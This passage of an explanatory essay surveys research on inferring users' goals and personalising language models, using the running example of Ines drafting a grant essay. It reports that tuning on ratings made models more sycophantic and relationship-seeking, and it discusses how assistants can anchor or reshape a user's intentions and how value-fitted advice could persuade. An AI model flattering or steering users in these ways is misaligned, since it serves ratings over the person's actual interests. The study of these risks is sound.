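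In the example, the assistant knew exactly how noisy Ines's choices were, but nobody knows that about a real person. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They show that without knowing the planner, even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't work out the reward, because for any reward, some planner would produce exactly the same behaviour.

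For instance, Ines might want problem-first essays and choose well, hate them and reliably choose what she hates, or want nothing and act out of habit. The last two explanations sound silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule them out by the usual method of preferring simpler explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so a sensible account of Ines and its opposite are about equally simple. They also argue, though they can't prove, that a sensible account is more complicated than the silly ones because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is.

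In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her hand is better than his. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her goals and beliefs in the second case are the opposite of those in the first, but both lead her to call.

Economists have the same difficulty when they try to infer what people value, what they expect and how much they discount the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a person with two options in each of two situations. A full account of that person's values, expectations and discounting requires eleven numbers, but the choice probabilities provide only two.

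Armstrong and Mindermann extend the argument to manipulation. Suppose a system shows people manipulative adverts, records that they buy the product and infers that they really like it. The purchases could be explained equally well by people pursuing a new goal well or pursuing their old goal badly. Ines's second application can be explained in the same two ways, and we can't tell which explanation is right from any log of her requests without some further assumption.

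People make such assumptions about each other all the time, mostly without noticing. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as pursuing it sensibly. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. People assume that she underestimated the work, as people tend to, not that she wanted to miss the deadline.

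Shah and colleagues also measured how much assumptions help a neural network infer goals. The network had to learn how simulated agents in grid mazes planned and what they wanted. Some of the agents were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. The researchers scored the network by how much reward someone would collect by acting on the goals it inferred. It scored 86% of the maximum on average when it started from the assumption that agents are nearly rational, 90% when it was given the agents' goals in some of the tasks, and 3% with neither.

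The network that scored 3% got the agent's goals almost completely wrong, yet it predicted the agent's moves better. In new mazes it correctly predicted 72% of a fully rational agent's moves, while the network that had assumed near-rationality predicted 64%. So an assistant that accurately predicts which drafts Ines will accept may still be wrong about why she accepts them.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares many kinds of irrational behaviour and finds that treating an irrational person as rational can leave an observer worse informed than ignoring the behaviour would. But a correct model of the person's mistakes makes the behaviour more informative. An observer who knows that Ines accepts nearly anything after eleven at night learns very little from her midnight acceptance, but would learn a lot from a midnight rejection. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015)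 describes a program that infers a person's false beliefs and temptations together with their preferences. The program reached the same kinds of conclusions as human judges who saw the same behaviour, which suggests that its assumptions resemble the ones people use.

### Goals that do not exist yet

All these methods look for a goal that the person already has. But a person may still be finding out what she likes, as when someone tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from watching someone like this. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the most the observer can learn is which option is best for her. Guessing whatever she picked last is a good way to find it. If the observer assumes that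 her estimates of what she likes converge on the truth, and that her choices follow those estimates with some randomness, the observer can infer how much she values each option.

Both assumptions require that she has a true preference to discover. If a person instead drifts towards whatever the assistant supplies, her choices will settle down in much the same way, and an observer who guesses that she wants what she picked last will be right more and more often.

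Asking her directly doesn't avoid the problem. Molinaro and colleagues cite experiments from 2008 in which people listed their objectives for a decision and often left out some they later recognised as important. Those objectives may have existed before the question, but research on constructed preferences suggests that people often have no preference to recall and form one when asked.

In classic experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people compare a bet that offered a good chance of a modest win with one that offered a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone who consulted a single stored ranking would not do both, so the form of the question had affected which bet people favored.

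Armstrong and Mindermann collect several later findings of this kind. The order of questions changes the values people report. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. In another, people judged which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

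Some people do have settled preferences. A programmer who always works in Python will say so however anyone asks, and Jo and colleagues accept that personalisation works for preferences like that. They expect it to fail on unfamiliar tasks, where the assistant has little history to go on and the user is least likely to know what they want. Ines's essay was an unfamiliar task because she had never written that kind before.

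### Three ways to act too early

Jo and colleagues describe a problem in which an assistant treats a prompt as a complete statement of what someone wants, when the person has not yet made the decisions involved. They name it after the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water, falls asleep and wakes to a flood. They describe three failures, and Ines's first evening could be an example of each.

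Premature execution means carrying out a request before the person has worked out their goal. Ines typed a one-line request and received two finished pages, so she never decided what the failed experiment was for. False satisfaction means the interaction feels successful at the time but works against what the person wants in the long run. Ines went to bed relieved, with an essay that may make her forgettable to the panels her career depends on. Anchoring is the paper's term for a first draft becoming the reference point for later ideas, as it did when she asked for an essay like the last one.

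The paper proposes a measure for each failure. To measure premature execution, it multiplies together how firmly the model committed to one version, how unclear the user was at that moment, and how much revision followed. It measures false satisfaction as the drop in the user's satisfaction between the end of the conversation and a later date, but researchers rarely have the follow-up data needed to calculate this.

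The measure of anchoring gives the final text a higher score the more it resembles the model's earlier suggestions. But a model that understood Ines perfectly and wrote the right essay the first time would also get a high score. The measure can't distinguish anchoring from success unless someone knows what she wanted before she saw the draft.

As a remedy, Jo and colleagues want assistants to estimate how far a person has got with a task and fit their help to that stage. Early on, the assistant would offer angles or ask what the main point is, and write a full draft only once there was an outline. It would weigh the expected harm of a wrong answer against the drawbacks of asking for more information, including the user's impatience. This resembles the calculation in the cooperative game, except that the harm of a wrong answer now includes damage to the person's own thinking.

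They base their case on studies of related behaviour and on a few conversations they ran with two existing systems. One often produced polished drafts too early, and the other asked generic questions that delayed any help. They have not measured how common the problem is. They also concede that many users prefer quick answers and may not welcome an assistant that makes them reflect. Ines, who had a deadline at midnight, might reasonably have preferred a quick answer too.

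### Training a model to help intentions form

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to help people who don't yet know what they want. They start with the example of a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and feels the draft is wrong without knowing why. Asking this user "What kind of tone do you want?" doesn't help. But after reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realises the essay should be revealing but restrained.

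To train a model on such cases, the researchers built a simulated user, a language model playing a person. They took existing stories, articles and drawings and had another language model list the requirements each one met. That model then wrote progressively vaguer versions of the requirements and arranged them in a tree, where "includes an animal" might sit above "includes a pet", and that above "includes a cat". The simulated user starts out aware of only the vaguest requirements. It becomes aware of a more specific one when the assistant asks about it directly or shows something that meets it, and a few near misses can also be enough. Until then, it can only make vague requests for something different.

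The assistant earns one point for each requirement the simulated user discovers and loses up to one point for a reply that is too long. The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on conversations that scored well. They compared the trained models with the untrained versions, with and without instructions to help users explore, and with CollabLLM, a model trained mainly to ask clarifying questions.

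In creative writing, the best version of Qwen3-8B scored 45% on discovery and used about a third less text than the same model with instructions only, which scored 39%. Its final pieces met 34% of the most specific requirements, compared with 31% for the instructions-only model. Llama showed no gain in technical writing. The discovery scores exclude requirements that every model or no model uncovered, and the figures for the final pieces exclude those that no model met, so both are useful mainly for comparing the models.

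Some of the advantage over CollabLLM comes from the test's design, because the simulated user can't answer open questions about requirements it hasn't discovered. However, the trained models also matched or beat the others when tested with CollabLLM's own simulated user, whose goals are fully formed from the start.

Then 75 people each wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the instructed one. With about 25 people per model, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. People who used the trained model were also more satisfied with what they had written and tended to finish sooner. These results are encouraging, but they measure satisfaction in a single session, which Jo and colleagues warn can be false.

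### Whether helping is also shaping

A model that helps someone form an intention may also influence which intention they form. Kim and colleagues' experiment can't test for this, because their simulated user has a complete tree of requirements before the conversation starts. The assistant can reveal parts of the tree but can't add to it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method models how people discover their intentions, not how they construct them, and that an assistant has more influence over people who begin with no direction.

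Real users don't have such a tree. Some participants said that the model "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs". It may have, but a person who formed her intention from the options on the screen could easily have the same impression, because the idea would feel like her own by the time she noticed that the model had offered it.

The training reward would also mean something different with real people. In the simulation, the assistant gets a point only when the user finds something that was already in the tree. If a company rewarded its assistant whenever a real user became more specific, the assistant would get the same reward for talking Ines into a new requirement as for uncovering one she was already inclined towards.

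Still, no helper avoids this influence entirely. A colleague who asks Ines what went wrong in the experiment steers her towards writing about it. A silent assistant would have left her with a blank page and a deadline, which would also have shaped the essay. Help comes close to discovering what she wants if she would have ranked the essays the same way after reflecting without it. The worry is more serious if her preferences left the ranking open and she could have settled it in several ways.

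The variety of the options therefore matters a lot. Kim and colleagues report that language models' suggestions were often too alike to help the simulated users, and some participants found the options "a bit standardised". If an assistant offers Ines three versions of the usual essay, she has a choice, but it doesn't help her arrive at the unusual one. The assistant could offer openings that differ more, or ask for her rough idea before showing her anything. Asking first would also leave a record of her thinking before the model influenced it.

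### An editable record of goals

Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft propose making such records a standard part of AI systems. The software would store a person's goals explicitly, in a form the person can read and edit, and look up the relevant ones when a new request arrives.

The goals would form a network. Each entry would answer seven questions about a goal: what the outcome is, who is responsible, who else is involved, when and where the work happens, why it matters and how to do it. The answers to "why" and "how" would link goals at different levels, so the assistant could point out that a safe essay might help Ines win the grant but hurt her career.

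The record would also keep a history of changes and show where each goal came from, distinguishing goals the person stated or endorsed from those the software only inferred. If the software inferred from Ines's first application that she prefers problem-first essays, the record would mark that preference as provisional, and she could delete it. Someone reviewing her case later could see whether the preference was added before or after the first draft, and whether she or the software added it. Researchers have begun to measure how much of a goal the model supplied, and Molinaro and colleagues think records of authorship could help with this.

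People may have another reason to write their own entries. In a study that Molinaro and colleagues cite, participants were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals written by AI, even though the AI's goals were just as relevant and better worded.

Nobody has yet tested the full proposal, and the proposal itself lists many difficulties. Software infers goals from what people have already done, which may not show what they want to do next. People's own reports of their goals are incomplete and change, so there is no reliable standard for checking the inferences. Constant requests to confirm entries would burden people, but an outdated record would mislead the assistant. The assistant might also fail to act on an accurate record, since models already lose track of requests that change during a conversation. An employer with access to the record could use it to monitor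 people or to decide which goals they should pursue.

Endorsement can also be unreliable. If the software shows Ines a well-worded goal at ten to midnight and asks her to confirm it, she may click yes for the same reasons she accepted the draft. The record would then list the software's guess as her stated goal. An entry in her own words, dated before the assistant showed her anything, would be much better evidence of what she intended.

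## Putting one person's goals into a model

Suppose Ines has written such an entry, saying that she wants to open with the failed experiment so that panels remember the question it left her with. A developer could use this entry and her other records by putting text about her in the prompt, training a short list of numbers to represent her, or training some of the model's weights for her alone. The later methods in this sequence generally need more data about Ines, and they are worse at preserving what a sentence like hers says.

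### A written profile in the prompt

Most commercial assistants personalise by adding text to the prompt, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X*, a large experiment on personalisation. This text comes from custom instructions that users write or from stored memory.

This method needs no training and can work with a single sentence of data, though the model has to process the text again every time. The text can include anything Ines can put into words, including a goal and her reason for it, and she can correct it if it is wrong. The method misses tastes that neither she nor the software can describe.

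Profiles written by software can also be too vague to help. For their experiment, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write profiles of people from their demographics, their own statements and their earlier conversations. One retired man had written about the value of teamwork. His profile ended with his wish for professionalism, "factual integrity, and a respectful tone". Almost everyone wants that, so it does little to help a model tailor its responses to him.

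In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to make better use of such material. They built 1.3 million examples, largely from Reddit discussions. Each example combines evidence about a user, such as past replies, with two responses to a new post, one of which that user should prefer. One version of their model reads the evidence directly. Another first infers whether the user prefers more, less or neither on each of 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness, and then writes a response to fit.

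Their approach was 54% accurate with only two past interactions, while earlier methods were 51% accurate with sixteen. Guessing between two responses would be right about 50% of the time, so a couple of interactions reveal very little about anyone. The Reddit data were also anonymous, so the researchers built each "user" from similar replies and kept only examples in which all the evidence agreed on at least one dimension, which made these users more consistent than real people.

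### A learned vector for each user

Ines's ratings may reflect tastes she couldn't describe. A common way to train a model on ratings is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It uses pairs of responses in which someone preferred one to the other, and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred response more likely and the other less likely.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) adapts this method to individuals in a version called P-DPO. Each user has a vector, a list of numbers that the software puts in front of the prompt as if it were a few extra words. Training adjusts these vectors together with the model weights that all users share.

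Suppose user u sees a prompt x and prefers response y₁ to response y₂. Training tries to reduce this quantity, averaged over all such comparisons:

loss = −[α × log σ(β × m(u)) + (1 − α) × log σ(β × m(u₀))]

m(u) = log(π(y₁|x,u) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x,u) / π₀(y₂|x))

Here π(y₁|x,u) is the probability that the model gives to response y₁ when it has the user's vector, and π₀ is the same probability before this training. The margin m(u) measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the other one. The function σ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

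The part with m(u) uses the user's own vector, and the part with m(u₀) makes the same comparison with a generic vector, u₀, that everyone shares. The weight α balances the two parts. At α = 1, training would use only the individual vectors, and at α = 0 only the generic one. Kirk and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weighted the two parts equally.

For example, suppose Ines preferred an opening about the failed experiment to one about the disease. With her vector, training has made the first opening four times as likely and the second opening half as likely. The margin is log 8, or about 2.08. If β is 0.5, σ gives 0.74, and the user-specific loss is 0.30. If training hasn't changed either opening's likelihood under the generic vector, that margin is 0, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. With equal weights, the total is about 0.50.

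Training can reduce this total by changing what the model does with either vector. But the generic vector also has to fit everyone else's comparisons. If most people prefer the opening about the disease, their comparisons will shift the generic vector toward that preference, and Ines's taste will remain mainly in her own vector.

A new user has no vector yet, so the model uses u₀ and treats that person as having the tastes that the training users shared. If Ines were new, she would probably get the usual essay until she had rated enough responses for the developer to train a vector for her.

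In the version that Kirk and colleagues tested, a user's vector is a mixture of ten components that all users share, so only ten numbers differ between people. They learned these numbers from about 45 ratings per person on average. The numbers take almost no storage, but they can only recombine patterns that training found across the whole group. If few other people share Ines's taste, there may be no mixture that expresses it. She also can't read the numbers to check what they imply about her.

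### Weights trained for one person

The deepest change is to train weights for Ines alone. Retraining a whole model for each user would be very expensive, so researchers usually train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A developer could train an adapter on Ines's past writing and load it whenever she uses the assistant.

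A typical adapter contains about 4.2 million numbers. A thousand users would need 4.2 billion, about half as many as a small language model has. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) replaces the adapter with a vector of about 32,000 numbers per user, which takes 130 times less storage and roughly halves the training time.

Separately trained adapters take up storage, and according to *PLUME* (2026), they also often overfit because people differ greatly in how much data they have and how good it is. Overfitting means learning the quirks of a few examples instead of the general pattern. For example, an adapter trained on Ines's three surviving essays might learn that she always mentions zebrafish.

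*From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews evidence that continued training on a narrow set of texts, without general material mixed in, damages a model's general abilities, including its ability to follow instructions. Adapters disturb the original model less than full fine-tuning, but they learn less. So training could produce an assistant that writes more like Ines but is less likely to do what she asks. Under proposals to keep training a model on one person's records for years, developers would have to solve this problem repeatedly.

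*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) avoids training for each user. A second network takes a summary of someone's preferences and history as input and produces an adapter for them in one step. This takes much less computation, but the adapter can't contain anything about Ines that the summary leaves out.

Much of a private adapter may not be specific to its user. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, looked for patterns in adapters trained separately for each user in one group, then measured how much of other users' adapters those patterns explained. The patterns consisted of 32 directions, fewer than 1% of those available, and accounted for between 54% and 68% of the change in the other adapters. In comparison, 32 random directions accounted for less than 1%.

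Sui and colleagues then built a system that keeps the common parts in shared weights and trains only eight numbers per user. It beat private adapters and every other method they tried on all 12 measures, across six tasks such as predicting a person's ratings. They also found that the usefulness of a shared direction varied a lot from request to request. In two of the tasks, differences between one user's requests accounted for 83% and 61% of the variation. Much of what looks like adapting to a person may therefore be adapting to that person's current request.

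### Testing personalised models on the people they were made for

Researchers often evaluate personalisation with simulated users, but Kirk and colleagues used real ones. In 2023, 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models for a dataset called PRISM. About two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to try models personalised with their own earlier answers.

Each participant compared four models. The first was the base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The second was the base model after DPO on everyone's pooled ratings, and the third was the base model after P-DPO, with the participant's own vector. The fourth was either the 8B model or a larger version with 70 billion weights, depending on the participant, and was given a prompt containing the participant's demographics, either alone or with a written profile.

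Participants held conversations on four subjects: anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they typed an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models without knowing which was which, and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a week's subscription.

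| Model | Picked after first reply | Ranked above base model | Rating relative to base | Weekly price relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, with individual vector | 31.8% | 59% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 58% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base model | 22.0% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Prompted with user information | 17.7% | 43% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The individually tuned model beat the prompted one in 65% of comparisons, although the prompts used 38 times as many tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) to describe each user. Adding information about the user to the prompt was worse than not personalising.

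But individual tuning added little to pooled tuning. The individually tuned model ranked above the pooled one 51% of the time, which is too close to half to show a difference. The ratings did differ, by about 1.5 points out of 100. Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general liked.

The small gap has several possible explanations, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. People's tastes in short replies may not differ much. Ten numbers and a few dozen ratings may not be enough to capture the differences that exist. Kirk and colleagues add that people with different tastes tend to ask about different things, so a model tuned on pooled ratings can learn to suit the people who usually ask each kind of question.

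The prompting result is also weak evidence of how well a current assistant would use a page that Ines had written about her goals. A bigger model did not help in this experiment, since participants rated the prompted 70B version about six points below the prompted 8B version. But the researchers had not optimised their prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than current assistants, which are much better at following long instructions.

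### What the tuned models did differently

Much of the tuned models' advantage came from longer replies. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. Each additional 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would pick a reply by 57%. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model no longer did worse than the base model in first choices or rankings.

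After this adjustment, the individually tuned model kept a small advantage over the base model, which the researchers take as a sign that the vectors captured something besides a preference for long replies. It also kept a small advantage in first choices, while the pooled model did not. In the final rankings, however, both tuned models had the same adjusted odds of coming first, so those rankings show no sign of a benefit from the individual vectors.

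Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed too readily and flattered the user. GPT-5.4, a language model, scored the replies on a scale from 1 to 10. Sycophancy rose by 0.50, and relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences, rose by 0.63. The replies became more specific, by 0.46, and slightly less opinionated.

Participants gave higher ratings to answers with the first three of these changes. With length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, an extra point of sycophancy with one 2.3 points higher, and an extra point of relationship-seeking with one 1.1 points higher. Specific answers are usually an improvement, but training on ratings cannot separate what helps people from what only pleases them. If Ines rates a draft highly because the assistant praised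 her idea, her vector may come to encode a preference for praise. Each participant spent about an hour on the study, so it didn't measure how such flattery affects people over days or months.

### What people said they wanted, two years apart

In 2023 the participants had also written a statement of how they wanted AI to behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them their old statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Nearly half made changes when invited to, mostly small ones. Of the 20 themes the researchers identified, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants. Meanwhile, daily use of language models rose from 5% to 32%.

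So people can use AI much more without changing what they say they want from it. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and the statements were mostly about general qualities such as honesty, politeness and clear explanations. Ines could have endorsed hers both times even if she had come to want a different kind of essay in between.

People found it most acceptable for an assistant to learn their preferences from their explicit instructions or ratings. They gave these methods an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from other information, such as demographics or facial expressions. Learning from their full chat history scored in between, because they thought it useful but felt it gave them less control.

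### How simulated users compared

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographics, statement and description of their values. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

Across all participants, the simulated rankings were close to the human ones. The version that held its own conversations ranked all four models in the same order as the participants did, while the version that used the real conversations swapped the top two. The simulations were much worse at matching individual preferences. They identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time from the real conversations and 32% of the time from their own, compared with 25% for guessing. The human ceiling was 69%, which is how often participants gave their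 highest rating to the model they ranked first.

The simulated users were also biased by the order of the models. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last 7%, whereas people showed only a slight preference for the last position. The simulated users avoided subjects such as abortion and kept returning to general policy debates. They were also far more flattering than real people, and this changed how the models behaved. When a real user became more sycophantic, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, whereas with a simulated user it became less so.

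GPT-4o is an old model, and newer methods train simulators specifically to imitate people. Still, the results suggest that a simulation can correctly show which of two methods people prefer on average while misrepresenting Ines. That is a problem for training an assistant to serve her, which depends on simulating her accurately.

### Adapting from feedback on the device

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, another study that included real people, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulation only as a starting point for assistants that offer help without being asked. They trained a model on a week of simulated daily life for each of 1,000 invented people. The model then adapted to its actual user through activation steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity, as in the rhyming experiments. The pattern came from the user's feedback, and everything ran on the user's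 own device.

In a study of 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and their satisfaction, trust and comfort increased over several sessions. These results could mean that the assistant was learning their preferences or that they were getting used to the assistant, so rising satisfaction can't show which of them adapted.

### Steering by measured values

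A developer could ask what a person cares about in life instead of learning from ratings. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a 57-item questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It measures 19 values, such as achievement, security and concern for others, relative to the person's own average. The researchers took 152 contrasting profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and tested models on invented dilemmas in which values conflict.

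The method first selects the values that matter for the question. A language model scores each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the software multiplies this by the value's importance to the person. Suppose Ines's importance scores are 0.6 for achievement, 1.0 for independent thinking and −0.5 for security, and she asks whether to open with the failed experiment. If the relevance scores are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.5. The software would then prompt the model to emphasise achievement and independent thinking and give security less weight.

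Using Llama 3.1 8B again, Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured how closely the order of the values in a response matched the order in the person's profile. A score of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The base model scored 0.13, and telling it the person's demographics made no difference. Including the full profile raised the score to 0.29, and including only the selected values raised it to 0.37. Adding activation steering to the selected values raised it to 0.48, and adding adapters instead raised it to 0.52. Each adapter corresponded to a value rather than a person, so two users who both prize achievement would share an adapter for it.

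A language model produced these scores, not the people whose profiles the researchers used. Fifty-one people checked some of the responses and saw only slightly more of the selected values in the prompted responses than in the base model's, a difference of 0.19 on a six-point scale. Neither the scores nor this check shows that anyone got advice they would endorse.

The method worked least well for people who most value power, status and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with models' default cautious, considerate manner. Ines, who wants her readers to admire her, might therefore get a weaker version of her own priorities than someone who mainly wants to help others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice written to fit a person's values will probably persuade them more. An accurate profile of Ines could therefore help a model serve her better, but would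 also make it better at changing her mind.

### Tastes, values or goals

None of these experiments put a goal like Ines's into a model. The P-DPO vectors came from comparisons between responses, so they capture which responses people prefer. A comparison can show that Ines liked one opening better than another, but not what she wanted the essay to achieve. A vector learned from her choices might lead the model to write about failed experiments in every application, including one where the story would hurt her chances.

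The comparisons are also limited to what models produce. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to each opening message, and training treated the higher-rated ones as what participants wanted. Such ratings, like Ines's choices between drafts, can't reveal a wish for something that wasn't among the options.

Values apply more widely than tastes, but they don't determine most of a person's goals. Someone who values achievement might write a safe essay to win a grant or an odd one to build a reputation. Xuan and colleagues use preference categories that are mostly about how the assistant should help, such as when to interrupt and how much to say. One category is closer to goals because it covers what the person wants to prioritise, such as saving energy over convenience.

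A written instruction is the most direct way to give a model a specific goal. It can include both what Ines wants, which is for panels to remember her question, and why she wants it. Weights and vectors are better suited to tastes she can't describe, such as how long a sentence should be. A developer could combine them with a written instruction, but a trained habit might then compete with her written goal, as the useless key did with the goal square in the grid experiment.

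## Testing whether the model has the person's goals

An assistant can seem to have learned Ines's goals when it has only learned what most grant applicants want. If nearly everyone prefers a short title, a model can correctly predict that she will too without having learned anything about her. A test of whether the model has her goals must therefore separate what it has learned about Ines from what it has learned about people in general.

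### What a fair test needs

The choices in the test have to be new to the model. If a developer trains an adapter on Ines's ratings of twenty openings, and the model then ranks those twenty as she did, it may only have memorized her ratings. She should also make the new choices before she sees any suggestion from the model.

The test also needs a baseline that makes the same prediction for everyone, based on the average person. The model has to beat this baseline to show that it has learned something about Ines.

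Finally, researchers have to measure her self-consistency, which is how often she gives the same answer when asked the same question again. They can't reasonably expect a model to match her answers much more often than she does, so they often divide the model's score by her self-consistency and call the result normalised accuracy.

Much of a high normalised score can come from predicting common answers. Suppose Ines answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later. A model matches 68 of her answers, so its normalised score is 68/80, or 85%. Predicting the most common answer every time, without using any information about Ines, would match 62, for a normalised score of 78%. The information the developer gave the model about her therefore added six correct answers, which is a third of the 18-answer gap between that baseline and her self-consistency.

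The normalised score also depends on how consistently she answers. If she repeated only 70 of her answers, the same 68 matches would give 97%. A model's score can rise because the person has become less consistent, so it helps to check both the number of matches and the number of repeated answers.

Self-consistency is only a practical ceiling, because a model can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Suppose Ines has a settled view on every yes-or-no question but carelessly gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. She will repeat her answers 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that knew all her settled views would match 90% of her answers, so a normalised score of 100% would still leave room for improvement.

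### Models of particular people

The best-known test of this kind produced numbers very close to the invented ones. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then put each transcript in a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched 69% of participants' answers. Participants repeated 81% of their own answers two weeks later, so the model's normalised score was 85%. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% on the same measure.

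In a later revision, Park and colleagues reran the study with the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5 and added participants' answers to other survey questions. This version matched 72.8% of answers, compared with 59.3% for always predicting the most common answer and 79.5% for participants' self-consistency. It closed two-thirds of the gap between those two figures, which is good evidence that it had learned about individuals. With the interviews alone it matched 69.4%, hardly more than the original version, so the extra answers seem to have helped more than the newer model did.

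Some of the questions were easy because the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Participants also played five games for real money, such as one in which they decided how much to share with someone else. The interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions for these games.

Larger studies of digital twins, as researchers call models like these, have been less encouraging. Many use Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 people each answered more than 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the original twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% of the human retest score. But that study did not compare the twins with a model that knew less about each person.

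Peng, Gui and colleagues made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. They scored accuracy by closeness, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scored 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%. The same model averaged 74.6% when it was given only people's demographics and 73.4% when it was given no information about them. Random answers would have scored 62.9%.

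They also measured, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins' answers moved exactly in step with people's, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1 did not help. The twins' answers therefore captured only a little of how people differed from one another. Similarly, the simulated participants in PRISM-X ranked models well on average but often missed an individual's favourite.

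In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) then compared twins and similar models with an even simpler predictor, the average of other people's answers to the same question. This average beat the models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On Twin-2K-500 it reached 92.6% of the retest score, while the twins reached 89.0%.

| Test | Model | Average-person baseline | Self-consistency | Share of gap closed |
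|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 68.0 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 33% |
| Park and colleagues, rerun with Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8 | 59.3 | 79.5 | 67% |
| Twin-2K-500, rescored by Ahn and colleagues | 72.7 | 75.6 | 81.6 | none |

The rows use different measures of accuracy, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

Ahn and colleagues used questions that participants had answered twice to test whether people's departures from the average were mostly random, which would help explain the twins' errors. They found that 61% of the variation in those departures was stable. Only a small part of the stable variation came from some people giving higher answers in general. Most of it was specific to the question, as when someone is careful with money but takes risks with her writing. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same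 question recovered 58%.

Ines's wish to open with the failed experiment is specific in the same way. A profile could correctly describe her as ambitious and independent without including this wish, and a model could not easily infer it. Fine-tuning may not help either. In both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a fine-tuned model with the original, the fine-tuned model recovered less of what was specific to each person and question.

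The models did much better on questions about public policy than on other questions, probably because people's records contained more about their politics. This may also explain some of the better results from the General Social Survey, which covers attitudes and backgrounds that come up in a long interview. A model of Ines will probably do well on questions close to what she has already told it. For personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also found that models often stayed near the population average, and warned that low average error is not evidence that a model behaves like a particular person.

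### Stated plans and actual decisions

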